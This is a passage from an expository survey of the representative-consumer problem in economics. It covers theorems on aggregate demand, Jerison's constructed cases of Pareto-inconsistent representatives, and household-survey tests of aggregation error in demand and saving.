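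Kirman and Koch (1986), in *Market Excess Demand in Exchange Economies with Identical Preferences and Collinear Endowments*, removed more of the differences between people. In their economies, everyone has the same preferences and owns the same mix of goods, and people differ only in how much of the mix they own. Any large enough number of such people can still generate any excess demand function with the three properties, again at prices away from zero. The relative incomes can follow any pattern chosen in advance, even a very nearly equal one, but not an exactly equal one, because everyone would then be identical. The choices of a large consumer with the shared preferences generally differ from the total, although Kirman remarks that this consumer is an obvious candidate for a representative.

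So assuming that people are similar does not justify treating them as one consumer. But the preferences that cause the problem have to be rather odd. For total demand to differ greatly from what any single consumer would choose, people with almost the same income must buy noticeably different things. Since these people share the same preferences, their Engel curves must bend sharply between one income and the next. Grodal reports that Engel curves for broad categories of goods bend gradually.

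Yves Balasko raised a different objection in 1986. The theorems of Debreu and of Kirman and Koch apply only to prices above ε, but economists know something about demand when a price approaches zero. The class of functions that could be an economy's excess demand over *all* prices is therefore much smaller than the theorems suggest. Kirman did not think this affected his argument, and he seems to be right for his purposes, because ε can be tiny, so violations of the weak axiom at ordinary prices remain possible. But Balasko's objection does weaken the claim that "anything" can happen in the aggregate.

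These theorems also do not show how often real economies behave this way, although Grodal and Werner Hildenbrand proved in 1989 that the weak axiom fails for almost all economies of one special type. For economies in general, the frequency depends on how tastes and incomes are actually distributed.

### Averaging patience and attitudes to risk

The results so far concern purchases, but similar problems arise when economists average people's utilities directly, as they often do in studying saving or public spending. Suppose two people are deciding about benefits they will share. The first values a benefit one year away at 0.5 of its present value, the second at 0.9, and each applies their own discount factor to every further year. If the group gives both people equal weight, it values a benefit at 1 now, 0.70 in one year, 0.53 in two years and 0.427 in three. Its discount factors from each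 year to the next are 0.70, 0.76 and 0.81. The group is less patient about the near future than the distant future, a pattern called present bias, although neither person has it.

This can make the group reverse its choice. Offered 100 now or 130 in a year, it takes the 100, because it values the 130 at only 91. Offered 100 in two years or 130 in three, it prefers to wait for the 130, which it values at 55.5 against 53 for the 100. Two years later, that second choice has become one between 100 now and 130 in a year, and the group takes the 100. Neither person would reverse alone, since the impatient one would take the 100 both times and the patient one would wait. The group could avoid the reversal by sticking to its original plan, but by the second year that would mean giving the patient person's wishes more than three times the weight of the impatient person's (0.81 against 0.25).

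In 2015 Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved that no weighted average of people with different constant discount factors is consistent over time. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, extended the idea to other kinds of preferences. They consider a family of utility functions V(x; a), in which x is an outcome and a is a number describing a person's tastes, such as a discount factor or a degree of risk aversion. For outcomes that everyone shares, a representative agent exists if the average of several people's utilities belongs to the same family:

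Σ_i λ_i V(x; a_i) = V(x; ā) for all x

The λ_i are weights that add up to 1, with at least two of them positive, and ā is the representative's taste. Jackson and Yariv assume that utility V is continuous in both the outcome x and the taste a, and that for at least one outcome it always rises or always falls as a increases. They prove that if a representative exists for every combination of tastes, V must have the form h(a)f(x) + g(x), so people may differ only in how much weight they put on one common function f.

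Few of the functions that economists use have this form. One popular family assumes constant relative risk aversion, which means that someone's willingness to gamble a given fraction of what they have doesn't depend on how much they have. The average of two people's utilities may not have this property even if each person's utility does. If one person's coefficient of risk aversion is 0.2 and the other's is 0.8, the coefficient of their average utility is 0.5 when the reward is 1 but about 0.24 when it is 100.

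The requirement is stricter when everyone consumes their own x_i and the representative consumes the average:

Σ_i λ_i V(x_i; a_i) = V(Σ_i λ_i x_i; ā) for every division of x

Only utility functions of the form c · x + h(a), with the same c for everyone, satisfy this. Suppose two people have equal weights and one gives a unit of consumption to the other. Average consumption doesn't change, so neither does the representative's utility. One person's loss must therefore equal the other's gain, however much either of them has. This requires an extra unit to be worth the same to everybody, but economists nearly always assume that it is worth less to people who have more.

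The paper's title is stronger than its theorems. Jackson and Yariv acknowledge that if people share an outcome and have concave utilities, meaning that each extra unit is worth less than the one before, then the average is also a concave utility function. A representative therefore exists in that wider class, but without the constant discount factor or constant risk aversion of the people it represents. The result for private consumption requires the equation to hold for every possible division, including absurd ones. Samuelson's planner, who always divides things optimally, can represent people with curved utilities. The theorems do count against the common shortcut of giving a whole country a utility function from the same family that economists use for individuals and reading its parameters as averages of people's tastes.

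### When differences make total demand more regular

Differences between people can also make total demand better behaved than individual demand. The best-known result of this kind is in *On the "Law of Demand"* (Hildenbrand, 1983), which assumes that everyone has the same demand function, that this function satisfies the weak axiom, and that incomes don't depend on prices. If each higher income bracket contains fewer people than the one below, total demand obeys the law of demand, even if individual demand does not.

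Chiappori and Ekeland give a short proof. When the price of a good rises, people switch to other goods, which always reduces their purchases of it. They also become poorer, which changes their purchases in proportion to −x · dx/dy, where x is the amount of the good they buy and y is income. This second effect works against the law of demand if richer people buy less of the good. But x · dx/dy is half the rate at which x² changes with income. If m(y) is the density of people at income y, integration by parts gives the average over the population:

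∫ x (dx/dy) m dy = −½ ∫ x² (dm/dy) dy

The right side can't be negative if the density m falls as income rises, assuming that people with no income buy nothing and that m reaches zero at the highest income. Purchases can decline with income only after they have risen from zero at lower incomes, where there are more people. Suppose purchases x climb from 0 to 10 over the lower half of the income range and then fall to 6 over the upper half. The square x² first rises by 100 and then falls by 64. If people are spread evenly within each half and 60% are in the lower half, the rise outweighs the fall by 60 to 25.6. If only 20% are in the lower half, the fall outweighs the rise by 51.2 to 20, and total purchases may rise with the price.

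Hildenbrand's result and Kirman and Koch's both concern populations whose members share the same preferences, and Kirman explains why the two are compatible. Hildenbrand's theorem applies to an infinitely large population with a finite average income. As the population in the Kirman–Koch construction grew towards infinity, its average income would become infinite.

Real income distributions rise to a peak before they fall. *Distribution of Income and Aggregation of Demand* (Marhuenda, 1995) extended the theorem to some distributions of this shape. *Empirical Evidence on the Law of Demand* (Jerison, Hildenbrand and Hardle, 1991) instead showed how to estimate the average income effects directly from household surveys, assuming that households with slightly more money would spend it as slightly richer households do. Chiappori and Ekeland report that British and French spending data support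 the law. Grodal reports estimates from British surveys for 1969–83, in which the average income effects had the required sign when the Engel curves combined up to four powers of income. With seven powers, there were very small violations. Total demand for broad categories of goods may therefore be fairly orderly, even though no theorem about rational individuals requires it.

*Transformations of the commodity space, behavioral heterogeneity, and the aggregation problem* (Grandmont, 1992) models differences in tastes by making many variants of one person's demand function. Each variant responds to prices as the original person would if every price were multiplied by a fixed factor, and the factors differ from person to person. A 10% rise in the price of food gives each person the budget share that someone with a slightly different factor had before. If people are spread thinly and evenly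 enough across the factors, the population looks almost the same after the change, so average budget shares hardly move. The group behaves like a single consumer who spends a fixed fraction of income on each good. Its demand satisfies the weak axiom, and the economy has one stable equilibrium.

The individuals don't need to be rational for this. Grandmont assumes only that they spend their whole income and respond to relative prices. Suppose two people, E and F, each have an income of 4. E buys (1.6, 0.8) at prices (2, 1) and (0.8, 1.6) at prices (1, 2). Each of E's bundles would have cost only 3.2 at the other prices, so E violates the weak axiom. F buys (0.4, 3.2) at the first prices and (3.2, 0.4) at the second. E's inconsistency doesn't show in their totals, (2, 4) and (4, 2), which are what a sensible consumer with an income of 8 would buy if they always spent half on each good. If both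 E and F had contradicted themselves at these two sets of prices, the totals would have violated the axiom too. Everyone in Grandmont's population can be inconsistent without making the total inconsistent, because they contradict themselves at different prices.

The general guarantee requires an enormous spread of tastes. Suppose the natural logarithms of the factors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, so that one standard deviation is a factor of about 22,000. A bound from Giraud and Quah then implies that a 10% price rise moves the average budget share by less than one percentage point. Kurt Hildenbrand (1998), in *On J.M. Grandmont's Modelling of Behavioral Heterogeneity*, argued that such a population isn't really diverse. In one of his examples, the original person regards two goods as close substitutes. As the factors spread out, nearly half the population comes to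 spend almost everything on the first good at any ordinary price, and nearly half on the second. Average spending is steady because almost everyone's spending is steady. Quah objected in a 2001 reply that this isn't always the reason. If the original person's budget shares keep rising and falling however extreme prices become, so do everyone else's, and the average can be steady only because the changes cancel out. *Behavioral Heterogeneity in Large Economies* (Giraud and Maret, 2002) constructs a population in which they cancel out exactly.

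Widely dispersed preferences don't produce the law of demand in every economy. Quah (1997), in *The Law of Demand when Income Is Price Dependent*, derived the law from such preferences for people who earn their incomes by selling what they own, but he had to assume that their preferences are unrelated to their possessions. Gjerstad's economy with three equilibria doesn't meet this assumption, because each person favours the good they own.

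In the tariff example, market data could not distinguish two populations whose members all had consistent preferences. Grandmont's result means that such market totals may also come from people whose individual choices are inconsistent but happen to balance out in the total. A representative consumer fits equally well in either case, so a good fit is no evidence that the individuals have consistent preferences.

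## Constructed cases of a representative consumer who disagrees with everyone

Kirman's essay has a diagram of Pareto inconsistency in which the representative's preferences differ greatly from those of everyone it represents. But Jerison (1997) points out in *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers* that the representative in that diagram matches the group's purchases only in the two situations being compared. Jerison sets a harder test, in which the representative consumer must reproduce total demand at all prices and all levels of total income. He also assumes a rule that fixes each person's income once prices and total income are known, which excludes only pure transfers between people. These conditions favour the representative consumer, but they are not far from what economists often see, because a country's purchases over time are usually consistent with the choices of a single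 rational consumer.

### Compensation along a path of prices

Economists use a person's purchases to work out what a price rise costs them. If someone buys x units of food and the price goes up by a tiny amount, they need x times that amount in extra income to stay as well off as before. Repeating this for one tiny rise after another gives

c′(p) = x(c(p), p)

where c(p) is the income that keeps the person at their original level of utility when the price is p. An economist can apply the same equation to the representative consumer by putting total demand in place of x. For the result to match what people need, though, total demand would have to show what they buy when each of them has been compensated exactly. It actually shows what they buy when the usual rule divides the compensation between them.

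In the food example, A and B each have an income of 100. A spends 20% of it on food and B spends 60%. If the price of food doubles, A needs 14.87 more to stay as well off and B needs 51.57, a total of 66.44. The representative consumer, who spends 40% of 200 on food, needs only 63.90. With fixed income shares, A and B each get half of every payment, which is too much for A and too little for B. A spends 20% of the excess on food, while B would have spent 60% of the missing money on it. Together they therefore buy less food than they would if the payments were exact, so each further price rise seems to cost the group less than it does.

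This error is not a Pareto inconsistency, because those can't arise when people have homothetic preferences and fixed income shares. If A and B split the 63.90 equally, A ends up better off than before the price rise and B ends up worse off.

### The covariance matrix

The error arises because B, who needs more compensation when food becomes dearer, would also spend more of any extra money on food. Jerison measures this association for every pair of goods with a covariance matrix:

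C = Σ_i d_i · M_i · (Z_i − X)ᵀ

Here d_i is the part of an extra unit of total income that goes to person i, and X lists the group's total purchases. M_i lists how much more of each good i buys with an extra unit of income. Jerison calls Z_i i's adjusted demand. For each good, it is roughly the rise in total income that would compensate i for a one-unit rise in the good's price. If i always gets a fixed share of total income, Z_i is i's purchases divided by that share. If i earns a living by selling a good, a higher price also raises i's income, so Z_i is lower for that good.

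With all prices at 1, A's adjusted demand for food is 20 / ½ = 40, and B's is 120. Total food purchases are 80. The entry of C for food is therefore ½ · 0.2 · (40 − 80) + ½ · 0.6 · (120 − 80) = 8.

This 8 is the difference between how A and B respond to prices and how their representative responds. Economists describe a consumer's willingness to switch between goods with a Slutsky matrix. Its entries show how purchases of each good respond to each price if the consumer also gets enough money to afford the old bundle. The matrix for total demand is the sum of the individual ones minus C:

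S = Σ_i S_i − C

For food, the individual entries are −16 for A and −24 for B, a total of −40. Subtracting 8 gives −48, so the representative consumer seems more willing to give up food than A and B are.

The Slutsky matrix of a single rational consumer is symmetric, meaning that the compensated response of food purchases to the price of housing equals the response of housing purchases to the price of food. It is also negative semidefinite, which means roughly that a compensated consumer never switches towards goods that have become more expensive. Each S_i has both properties. The total is symmetric only if C is too, so a representative consumer requires a symmetric C. If C is also positive semidefinite, subtracting it keeps the total negative semidefinite, and a representative consumer exists. But positive semidefiniteness isn't necessary, because people's own switching may be strong enough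 to outweigh a covariance of the wrong sign.

With two goods, C is always symmetric. With three or more, it is symmetric only under restrictive conditions. Suppose two people each have an income of 100 and receive a fixed share of total income, and all prices are 1. One spends 50 on food, 30 on housing and 20 on travel, and would divide an extra 10 into 3, 3 and 4. The other spends 30, 50 and 20, and would divide an extra 10 into 2, 3 and 5. The entry of C that pairs extra food with existing housing is −1. The entry that pairs extra housing with existing food is 0, because both people would spend 3 of the extra 10 on housing. C is therefore not symmetric, and no single consumer could have the two people's total demand, even though each of them behaves like an ordinary consumer.

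Symmetry requires one such equality to hold at all prices and incomes when there are three goods, and 1,711 when there are 60. Jerison showed that with at least three goods, small changes in people's preferences destroy the symmetry, so a typical economy has no representative consumer.

The other condition is easier to believe. When people have fixed income shares, C is positive semidefinite if their purchases move further apart when everyone's income rises by the same small amount. For example, if A and B buy 20 and 60 units of food, and would buy 22 and 66 with 10 more in income each, the gap between them grows from 40 to 44. Jerison cites studies of French, British and American household spending consistent with this pattern. The pattern may fail for narrowly defined goods that only poorer households buy, since richer households all buy none.

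In *Beyond the Mean*, Maes and Malhotra (2024) set a stricter standard, that the representative consumer must respond to a small, compensated price change as the people it represents do on average. For people with equal incomes, the covariance between how much of a good they buy and how much more they would buy with extra income must then be zero. This means the variance of their purchases must stay the same as their incomes rise, which economists can check if they know the variance of demand as well as its mean. People with Gorman's parallel Engel curves pass this test. A and B fail it because the variance of their food purchases rises from 400 to 484 when their incomes rise from 100 to 110.

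Such a failure matters more for some goods than for others. *Consumer Welfare Under Individual Heterogeneity* (2023) compares a representative-agent model with estimates that allow for differences between people. The two differ on the second-order effect of a price change on welfare, which depends on how people adjust their purchases. The representative-agent figure was off by 1.4% for food and 25.5% for services.

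### A price rise that only the representative accepts

A and B's representative misjudged the total compensation but never disagreed with both of them. To get a large Pareto inconsistency, Jerison started with two people with homothetic preferences and then changed how they behave when they become slightly poorer.

The two consumers, G and H, have equal incomes, and there are two goods, each with a price of 1. G spends a fixed share of income on good 1, about 81%. H always buys three units of good 1 with each unit of good 2. If the price of good 1 doubles, H's bundle of four units costs 7 instead of 4, so H needs 75% more income. Jerison chose G's budget share so that G needs 75% more as well. At intermediate prices they need slightly different amounts. If the price rises by half, for example, G needs 38.7% more and H needs 37.5% more. At this stage of the construction, their representative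 also needs 75% more income when the price doubles.

Jerison then made G and H buy less of good 1 whenever they are worse off than at the start, and left their purchases unchanged otherwise. If someone's utility is t below its starting level, their purchases of good 1 are multiplied by exp(−10,000 t²), and they spend the rest of their income on good 2. Utility starts at 1 for G and 0.75 for H. At the original prices, a 2% fall in income would reduce purchases of good 1 by about 98% for G and about 90% for H.

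When the price doubles, G and H still need exactly 75% more income, because someone who stays as well off as before never reaches the altered range. Their representative's path does reach it. As the price starts to rise, G and H receive equal payments, which are slightly too small for G, so G buys much less of good 1. That lowers total purchases, so the next payment is smaller, and soon the payments are too small for H as well. By the time the price has risen by about 20%, neither buys much of good 1, and further rises cost the representative almost nothing. When the price has doubled, the representative has needed only about 12% more income, so G and H need over 1.56 times as much income as their representative does.

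Suppose a government doubles the price of good 1 and raises everyone's income by 40%. G and H are both worse off, since each would need a 75% raise to be as well off as before. The representative consumer is better off, since it would need only 12%. Jerison checked numerically that total demand meets the Slutsky conditions, so one rational consumer would buy exactly what the group buys.

The example depends on very strange behaviour. Good 2 is inferior for both people, meaning that they buy less of it as they get richer. In the introduction, Jerison calls it a Giffen good, which people buy more of when its price rises. It is hard to imagine anyone almost giving up something that took three quarters of their budget because their income fell by 2%. Jerison (2006), in a revision of *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers*, adds that inconsistencies this large also require a Giffen good for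 the representative consumer. An economist who saw no sign of one in total demand could therefore rule out a disagreement this large.

Smaller disagreements are harder to rule out. Any smooth utility function can be the utility of a Pareto inconsistent representative for some population of nearly identical people. We therefore can't tell from the fitted function alone whether at least one person shares each of the representative's preferences.

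Jerison showed in a 1984 paper that if a path between two situations leaves everyone equally well off throughout, the representative must be indifferent between the two. The example avoids this result because G and H need the same income at the original price and at the doubled price but not in between, so no such path connects the two situations. This is possible because H uses the goods in fixed proportions while G will substitute one for the other. With two people and two goods, Jerison proved that a representative consumer is never Pareto inconsistent if the covariance matrix is nonzero at all prices. The proof doesn't extend to larger groups.

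### How large the disagreement can be

Most known cases of Pareto inconsistency are far milder. In the first numerical example, from Jerison's 1984 paper, two people each receive a fixed share of total income, and their preferences are close to those of consumers who spend a constant share of their budget on each good. A payment of less than 0.5% of total income would bring their representative into agreement with them. *The consistency of welfare judgments with a representative consumer* (Dow and Werlang, 1988) also shows that the representative's utility can rise when everyone becomes worse off. The inconsistency in its example is larger, but Jerison notes that the example relies on people's incomes jumping as prices or total income change.

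Jerison also proved a lemma that limits the disagreement in any group. If the representative consumer chose the old total bundle when it could have bought the new one with money to spare, then at least one real person also prefers the old situation. At the old prices, everyone's new purchases together cost less than their combined old income, so at least one person's new purchases cost less than that person's old income. That person could have bought the same things before and had money left over, so they were better off before. A Pareto inconsistency is therefore possible only when neither total bundle was affordable with money to spare in the other situation, so that the comparison depends on what the representative would choose at prices in between.

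Suppose the representative consumer always spends half its income on each of two goods (Cobb–Douglas preferences). With an income of 100 and prices of 1, it buys 50 units of each. If the price of the first good doubles, those purchases cost 150, so by the lemma any total income above 150 leaves at least one person better off than before. An income of y now buys y/4 units of the first good and y/2 of the second, which would have cost ¾y at the old prices. If that is less than 100, meaning that y is below about 133, someone is worse off than before. The representative needs 141.4 (100 × √2) to be as well off as before. If there is an income at which everyone is exactly as well off as before, it lies between 133 and 150, within about 6% of the representative's figure. Other Cobb–Douglas budget shares give tighter limits.

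The lemma allows a much wider range for G and H. They start by spending about 78% of their income on good 1, so their old purchases cost about 78% more when its price doubles. The 75% they actually need is within that limit. Their representative needs only 12% because its demand for good 1 collapses, which a Cobb–Douglas consumer's demand never does.

Macroeconomists nearly always give their representative consumer homothetic preferences. In 1987 Robert Lucas calculated that such a consumer, fitted to American data, would give up 42% of its initial consumption to raise consumption growth from 3% to 6% a year. Real people may value growth much less, and Jerison wanted to know whether Pareto inconsistency could explain this kind of surprising result. Jerison built groups of two people who have equal shares of total wealth but differ in how willing they are to trade earlier consumption for later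 consumption. Each group's representative has standard macroeconomic preferences and chooses the faster growth when interest rates rise.

In one version, the representative has Cobb–Douglas preferences and values consumption a year later at 0.95 of its present value. Its consumption grows by 3% a year at an interest rate of 8.4% and by 6% at 11.58%. Jerison found that the disagreement was largest when year 30 divided early from late consumption. Even then, the wealth that both people needed to be as well off after the change differed from the representative's figure by slightly less than 3.4%. In another version, with a representative less willing to shift consumption between years, the largest difference was about 2.2%. Jerison thought these cases were close to the worst possible, but he could prove only weaker limits of 11.8% and 9.6%. Even at those limits, the error would be much too small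 to account for Lucas's 42%.

These results considerably weaken Kirman's third charge for the models he had in mind. A representative consumer with homothetic preferences who fits total demand perfectly can't be very far from everyone when prices change by ordinary amounts, and Jerison reaches a similar conclusion for people with fixed income shares who have no inferior goods. But these results apply only to groups that have a representative consumer, and with three or more goods most groups don't. They also cover only cases in which the representative opposes everyone. When a policy helps some people and hurts others, the representative may still badly misjudge the balance of gains and losses, as in the earlier tariff example.

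### What Pareto consistency makes possible

Dow and Werlang's second result explains why economists single out disagreement with *everyone*. They proved that if a representative consumer never disagrees with the whole group, its preferences match those of some social welfare function, and they showed how to construct that function.

If two situations leave each person equally well off, a Pareto-consistent representative must be indifferent between them. If it preferred one, a slight cut in everyone's income there would make that situation worse for every person, but the representative would still prefer it. The representative's utility therefore depends only on how well off each person is, and it rises when everyone's utility rises, so it is a social welfare function. Conversely, a ranking based on a social welfare function can't favour a change that makes everyone worse off. An economist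 can therefore read the representative's preferences as a judgement about welfare exactly when they are Pareto consistent.

The economist does not also need to assume Samuelson's planner, who always divides income in the best way. Jerison gives an example with two people who each have an income of 2. When prices are 1, one person spends half their income on good 1 and would spend half of any small extra amount on it. The other spends 62.5% on good 1 but would spend only 37.5% of a small extra amount on it. The person who buys more of the good has the lower marginal propensity to buy it, so the covariance matrix isn't positive semidefinite. Jerison had proved in *Optimal Income Distribution Rules and Representative Consumers* (1994) that the matrix must be positive semidefinite if the division of income is optimal for some social welfare function, so the equal split isn't optimal for any.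 Yet the representative's utility is a weighted sum of the two people's utilities, so it never falls when both of theirs rise.

In this example, each person's utility contains the square of their income. At the equal split, an extra unit of income adds the same amount to either person's utility, so a very small transfer leaves the sum of their utilities almost unchanged. The equal split therefore meets the first-order conditions for maximizing that sum. But a larger transfer in either direction raises the sum, so the equal split is its minimum. In the version of the work published in 2023, Jerison examines when the existence of a representative consumer implies that these conditions hold. For social welfare functions that add up a term for each person, the conditions are essentially equivalent to a symmetric Slutsky matrix for the combined demand of every *pair* of consumers. Symmetry for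 the whole group is not enough, because asymmetries in different pairs could cancel out.

Even a Pareto consistent representative may be a poor guide for policy. Dow and Werlang's theorem guarantees that the representative's preferences match some social welfare function, but a government or its citizens might not accept that function. Jerison points out that for small changes the representative's preferences work much like a test of whether the winners could compensate the losers. Richer people count for more, as they do with Eisenberg's consumer.

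## Household surveys compared with aggregate data

Jerison's examples show that a representative consumer can be wrong, but they don't measure the error in one fitted to a real country. For a long time economists had little data except a country's total purchases, so they asked whether a single rational person could have made them. Consumer theory places three restrictions on such a person's purchases. The first, homogeneity, is that purchases stay the same if all prices and total spending double. The other two are the symmetry and negative semidefiniteness of the Slutsky matrix.

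Aggregate data often violated the three restrictions. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Angus Deaton* (2015), Anton Barten rejected all three on Dutch data in 1969. Deaton tried similar models on British data for 1900–1970 and found weaker evidence against rationality, especially for homogeneity. Deaton and Muellbauer (1980), in *An Almost Ideal Demand System*, fitted their more flexible system to aggregate British data and again rejected all three.

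Deaton and Muellbauer thought the failures of homogeneity and symmetry were more likely to mean that the model was wrong than that people weren't rational. They suspected that the model didn't add up different households carefully enough. This could easily explain the failure of symmetry, since the covariance matrix that Jerison studied is rarely symmetric when there are three or more goods. It is a less obvious explanation for the failure of homogeneity, because if all prices and every household's spending double, no household changes what it buys, so the totals don't change either. Aggregation can produce an apparent failure only if the distribution of income moves along with prices, for example because inflation shifts wealth from savers to borrowers. Deaton and Muellbauer also suspected that demand depends on more than current prices and spending, for instance because some households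 can't borrow.

An economist who has only the totals can't tell these explanations apart, which is Kirman's fourth charge. *What Do Aggregate Agricultural Supply and Demand Curves Mean?* (1989) quotes the econometrician Phlips, who admitted that he and most of his colleagues preferred "simply to ignore this aggregation problem".

### Aggregation factors

In *What Do We Learn About Consumer Demand Patterns from Micro Data?*, Blundell, Pashardes and Weber (1993) used British surveys of about 4,000 households a year from 1970 to 1984 to compare demand equations for households with several kinds of equations for aggregate demand. They concluded that aggregate data alone are unlikely to give reliable estimates of how demand responds to prices and income.

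Some algebra shows where the estimates go wrong. Suppose that at fixed prices a household with spending x devotes this share of it to some good:

w = a + β ln x + λ (ln x)²

Let m be the log of average spending. Weighting each household's share by its spending, as before, gives the aggregate share

W = (a + βg + λh) + (β + 2λg) · m + λm²

where g is the weighted average of ln(x / average spending) and h is the weighted average of its square. Both are zero if everyone spends the same amount, and both grow with inequality. Denton and Mountain (2007), in *Exploring the Effects of Aggregation Error in the Estimation of Consumer Demand*, use this form. Terms like g and h, which carry information about the distribution into an equation for totals, are what Blundell and colleagues call aggregation factors.

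If λ is zero and g never changes, an economist who fits the household equation to totals gets the right slope, β, but the wrong intercept. If λ isn't zero, the slope is also off, by 2λg. The more serious problem is that g may change. Suppose λ is zero but inequality rises as the country gets richer, so that g rises by 0.1 whenever m rises by 1. The fitted slope is then 1.1β, because it attributes an effect of inequality to income.

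Blundell, Meghir and Weber (1993), in *Aggregation and consumer behaviour*, conclude that economists can estimate household behaviour from aggregate data if the factors are stable over time. But economists need household data to find out whether the factors are stable.

Aggregate demand equations need to account for household composition as well as income. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reports clear evidence that budget shares vary with the number of children in a household and the ages of its members. If families with children devote five percentage points more of their budgets to food than other families do, the aggregate equation needs a term for those families' share of total spending. Without that term, the effect of a falling birth rate on food spending would look like a change in tastes.

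Blundell and colleagues' other main finding is that aggregate models with certain aggregation factors, a trend and seasonal terms forecast some goods at least as well as household models do. This is compatible with the first finding because forecasting requires only W, not its separate parts. The economist with a slope of 1.1β will forecast well as long as inequality keeps rising with income at the old pace. Even if the equation omits g, a trend can stand in for it as long as g changes smoothly. But if a tax reform raises everyone's income in the same proportion and leaves inequality unchanged, the equation with the 1.1β slope will overstate the effect by 10%.

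### How large the errors are

Economists usually report demand estimates as elasticities, the percentage change in purchases when a price or income rises by 1%. Denton and Mountain collected 21 published articles that estimated the Almost Ideal system or its quadratic extension, and found that 15 used aggregate data. They then calculated how much the elasticities would differ between the household and aggregate levels under realistic amounts of inequality.

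They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all incomes are equal and close to 1 if one household has everything. Among 28 rich and middle-income countries, it ranged from 0.247 in Denmark to 0.495 in Mexico, with a median of about 0.33. If incomes are lognormal, meaning that their logs follow a bell curve, g is about 0.10 for Denmark, 0.44 for Mexico and 0.18 at the median.

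In later work, Denton and Mountain distinguish three elasticities that economists often confuse. Suppose a household with the mean income spends 30% of it on food, and that this share falls by 0.1 for each unit rise in log income. Suppose also that, if real income stayed the same, the share would rise by 0.1 for each unit rise in the log price of food. Their formulas then give the following values.

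| | Household with mean income | Whole population | Household model fitted to totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income elasticity, median inequality | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Income elasticity, Mexico's inequality | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Price elasticity, median inequality | −0.57 | −0.54 | −0.55 |
| Price elasticity, Mexico's inequality | −0.57 | −0.49 | −0.51 |

A government that wants to know how much revenue a food tax would raise needs the middle column. The model fitted to totals gets the income elasticity exactly right. *Aggregation and Other Biases in the Calculation of Consumer Elasticities* (Denton and Mountain, 2011) proves that this holds for any income distribution, provided that all incomes rise in the same proportion. The model's price elasticity is slightly off because a rise in the price of food lowers real incomes, and the household equations measure that loss with the mean-income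 household's 30% food share, while the fitted model uses the lower share of the whole population.

The largest errors in the table come from misusing household data. Suppose an economist estimates the household equations correctly but reports the elasticity at mean income as the population's elasticity. At Mexico's level of inequality, this overstates the response to a price rise by about 15%, a larger error than the economist would have made with only aggregate data.

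Denton and Mountain (2015), in *Biases in Consumer Elasticities Based on Micro and Aggregate Data*, calculated such errors for four demand models and two income distributions, using parameter values from published studies. The largest error was 26%. The errors generally grew with inequality, the rank of the demand system, and how far the income elasticity was from one. They come only from aggregation and interpretation, and ordinary statistical error is additional.

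A good's income elasticity can even have opposite signs for a household and for the population. Suppose a good takes 2% of the budget at the mean income and the share falls by 0.018 for each unit rise in log income. At median inequality, its income elasticity is 0.1 for the household with the mean income and about −0.07 for the population. That household buys slightly more of the good after a 1% raise, but if everyone gets a 1% raise, total purchases fall because richer households cut back. Both elasticities are correct, but an economist who confused them would predict a change in the wrong direction.

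### Testing Gorman's condition on households

Gorman's condition requires straight, parallel Engel curves, and household surveys have provided evidence against straight ones since the 1940s. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits Working (1943) and Leser (1963) with showing that spending on individual goods isn't linear in total spending. For food, a budget share that falls linearly with the log of total spending is accurate enough, but other goods need the squared log term that Banks, Blundell and Lewbel added.

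These studies have to assume something about the shape of the curves and about how unobserved tastes enter them. Cherchye and colleagues found a way to test Gorman's condition without such assumptions. In Gorman's formula for indirect utility, b is the price of a unit of utility, and everyone must face the same b. Suppose a household's purchases change by a list of amounts Δ between two quarters, in which prices are p₁ and p₂. If the household is rational and has preferences of Gorman's form, then

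(b₂ / b₁) · (p₁ · Δ) ≥ p₂ · Δ

Each household's purchases therefore limit the ratio b₂/b₁, and the test is whether one ratio can satisfy every limit. Suppose the price of food rises from 1 to 1.2 while the price of clothing stays at 1. One household buys 10 more units of food and changes nothing else, so the ratio must be at least 1.2. Another buys 10 fewer units of clothing, so the ratio can be at most 1. Each household may be rational, but no ratio satisfies both limits, so the two households cannot have a representative consumer of Gorman's kind.

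Cherchye and colleagues applied the full version of this test to 342 Spanish couples, using a government survey that recorded their purchases of 15 groups of nondurable goods over five consecutive quarters. In every couple the husband worked full-time and the wife was out of the labour force, so the sample was fairly uniform. Individually, 326 of the couples (95%) behaved like rational consumers, but as a group those 326 failed Gorman's condition.

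Cherchye and colleagues also tested whether several representative consumers could work where one had not. They sorted the couples by age, schooling, household size and number of children into 52 groups, 34 of which had more than one couple. All 34 failed the test for a representative consumer, including groups of only two couples. The researchers then ignored demographics and used an algorithm to find the smallest number of groups that would pass. It needed between 90 and 103 groups, with fewer than four couples per group on average, and the largest group it could build had 19 couples.

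This is strong evidence against exact aggregation, but the test doesn't account for chance. Surveys record spending with errors, and a couple who stock up on cleaning products in one quarter may appear to have different preferences from their neighbours. Some of the 90 groups probably reflect this kind of noise. The test also doesn't measure how far a population departs from exact aggregation. It rejects a population whose Engel curves are almost parallel, even though a representative consumer would forecast that population's spending quite well.

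### Saving over time

Economists also fit representative consumers to decisions about how much to spend now and how much to save. In the standard theory, a household lets its consumption grow faster when interest rates are high, because waiting pays more:

growth of ln c = σ · (r − ρ) + surprises

Here c is the household's consumption, r is the interest rate, ρ measures impatience and σ is the household's willingness to shift consumption between years. Averaging this equation over households gives the average growth of log consumption. National accounts record total consumption, so an economist can use them to calculate only the growth of the log of average consumption.

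Growth in average consumption can differ widely from the average growth in households' log consumption. Suppose two households consume 50 and 150 one year and 60 and 140 the next. Average consumption is 100 both times, so its growth is zero. But the first household's log consumption rises by 0.18 and the second's falls by 0.07, an average rise of nearly 0.06. The difference comes entirely from the fall in inequality. *Idiosyncratic Income Risk and Aggregate Fluctuations* (2021) shows that adding up the household equations produces an aggregate equation with terms that a representative household's equation lacks. If those terms move with interest rates, omitting them makes the estimate of σ wrong.

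Orazio Attanasio and Guglielmo Weber checked this in 1993 with British household surveys. Because the surveys interviewed different people each year, the two economists tracked averages for people born in the same period. They estimated a higher σ when they averaged the logs of consumption, as the theory requires, than when they took the log of average consumption. In the aggregate version, consumption also appeared to follow predictable changes in income, which the theory rules out. Much of the evidence for this disappeared when they averaged the logs. As with the consumption puzzle in Kirman's essay, economists who trusted the aggregate data would have blamed the theory of the household for an error caused at least partly by aggregation.

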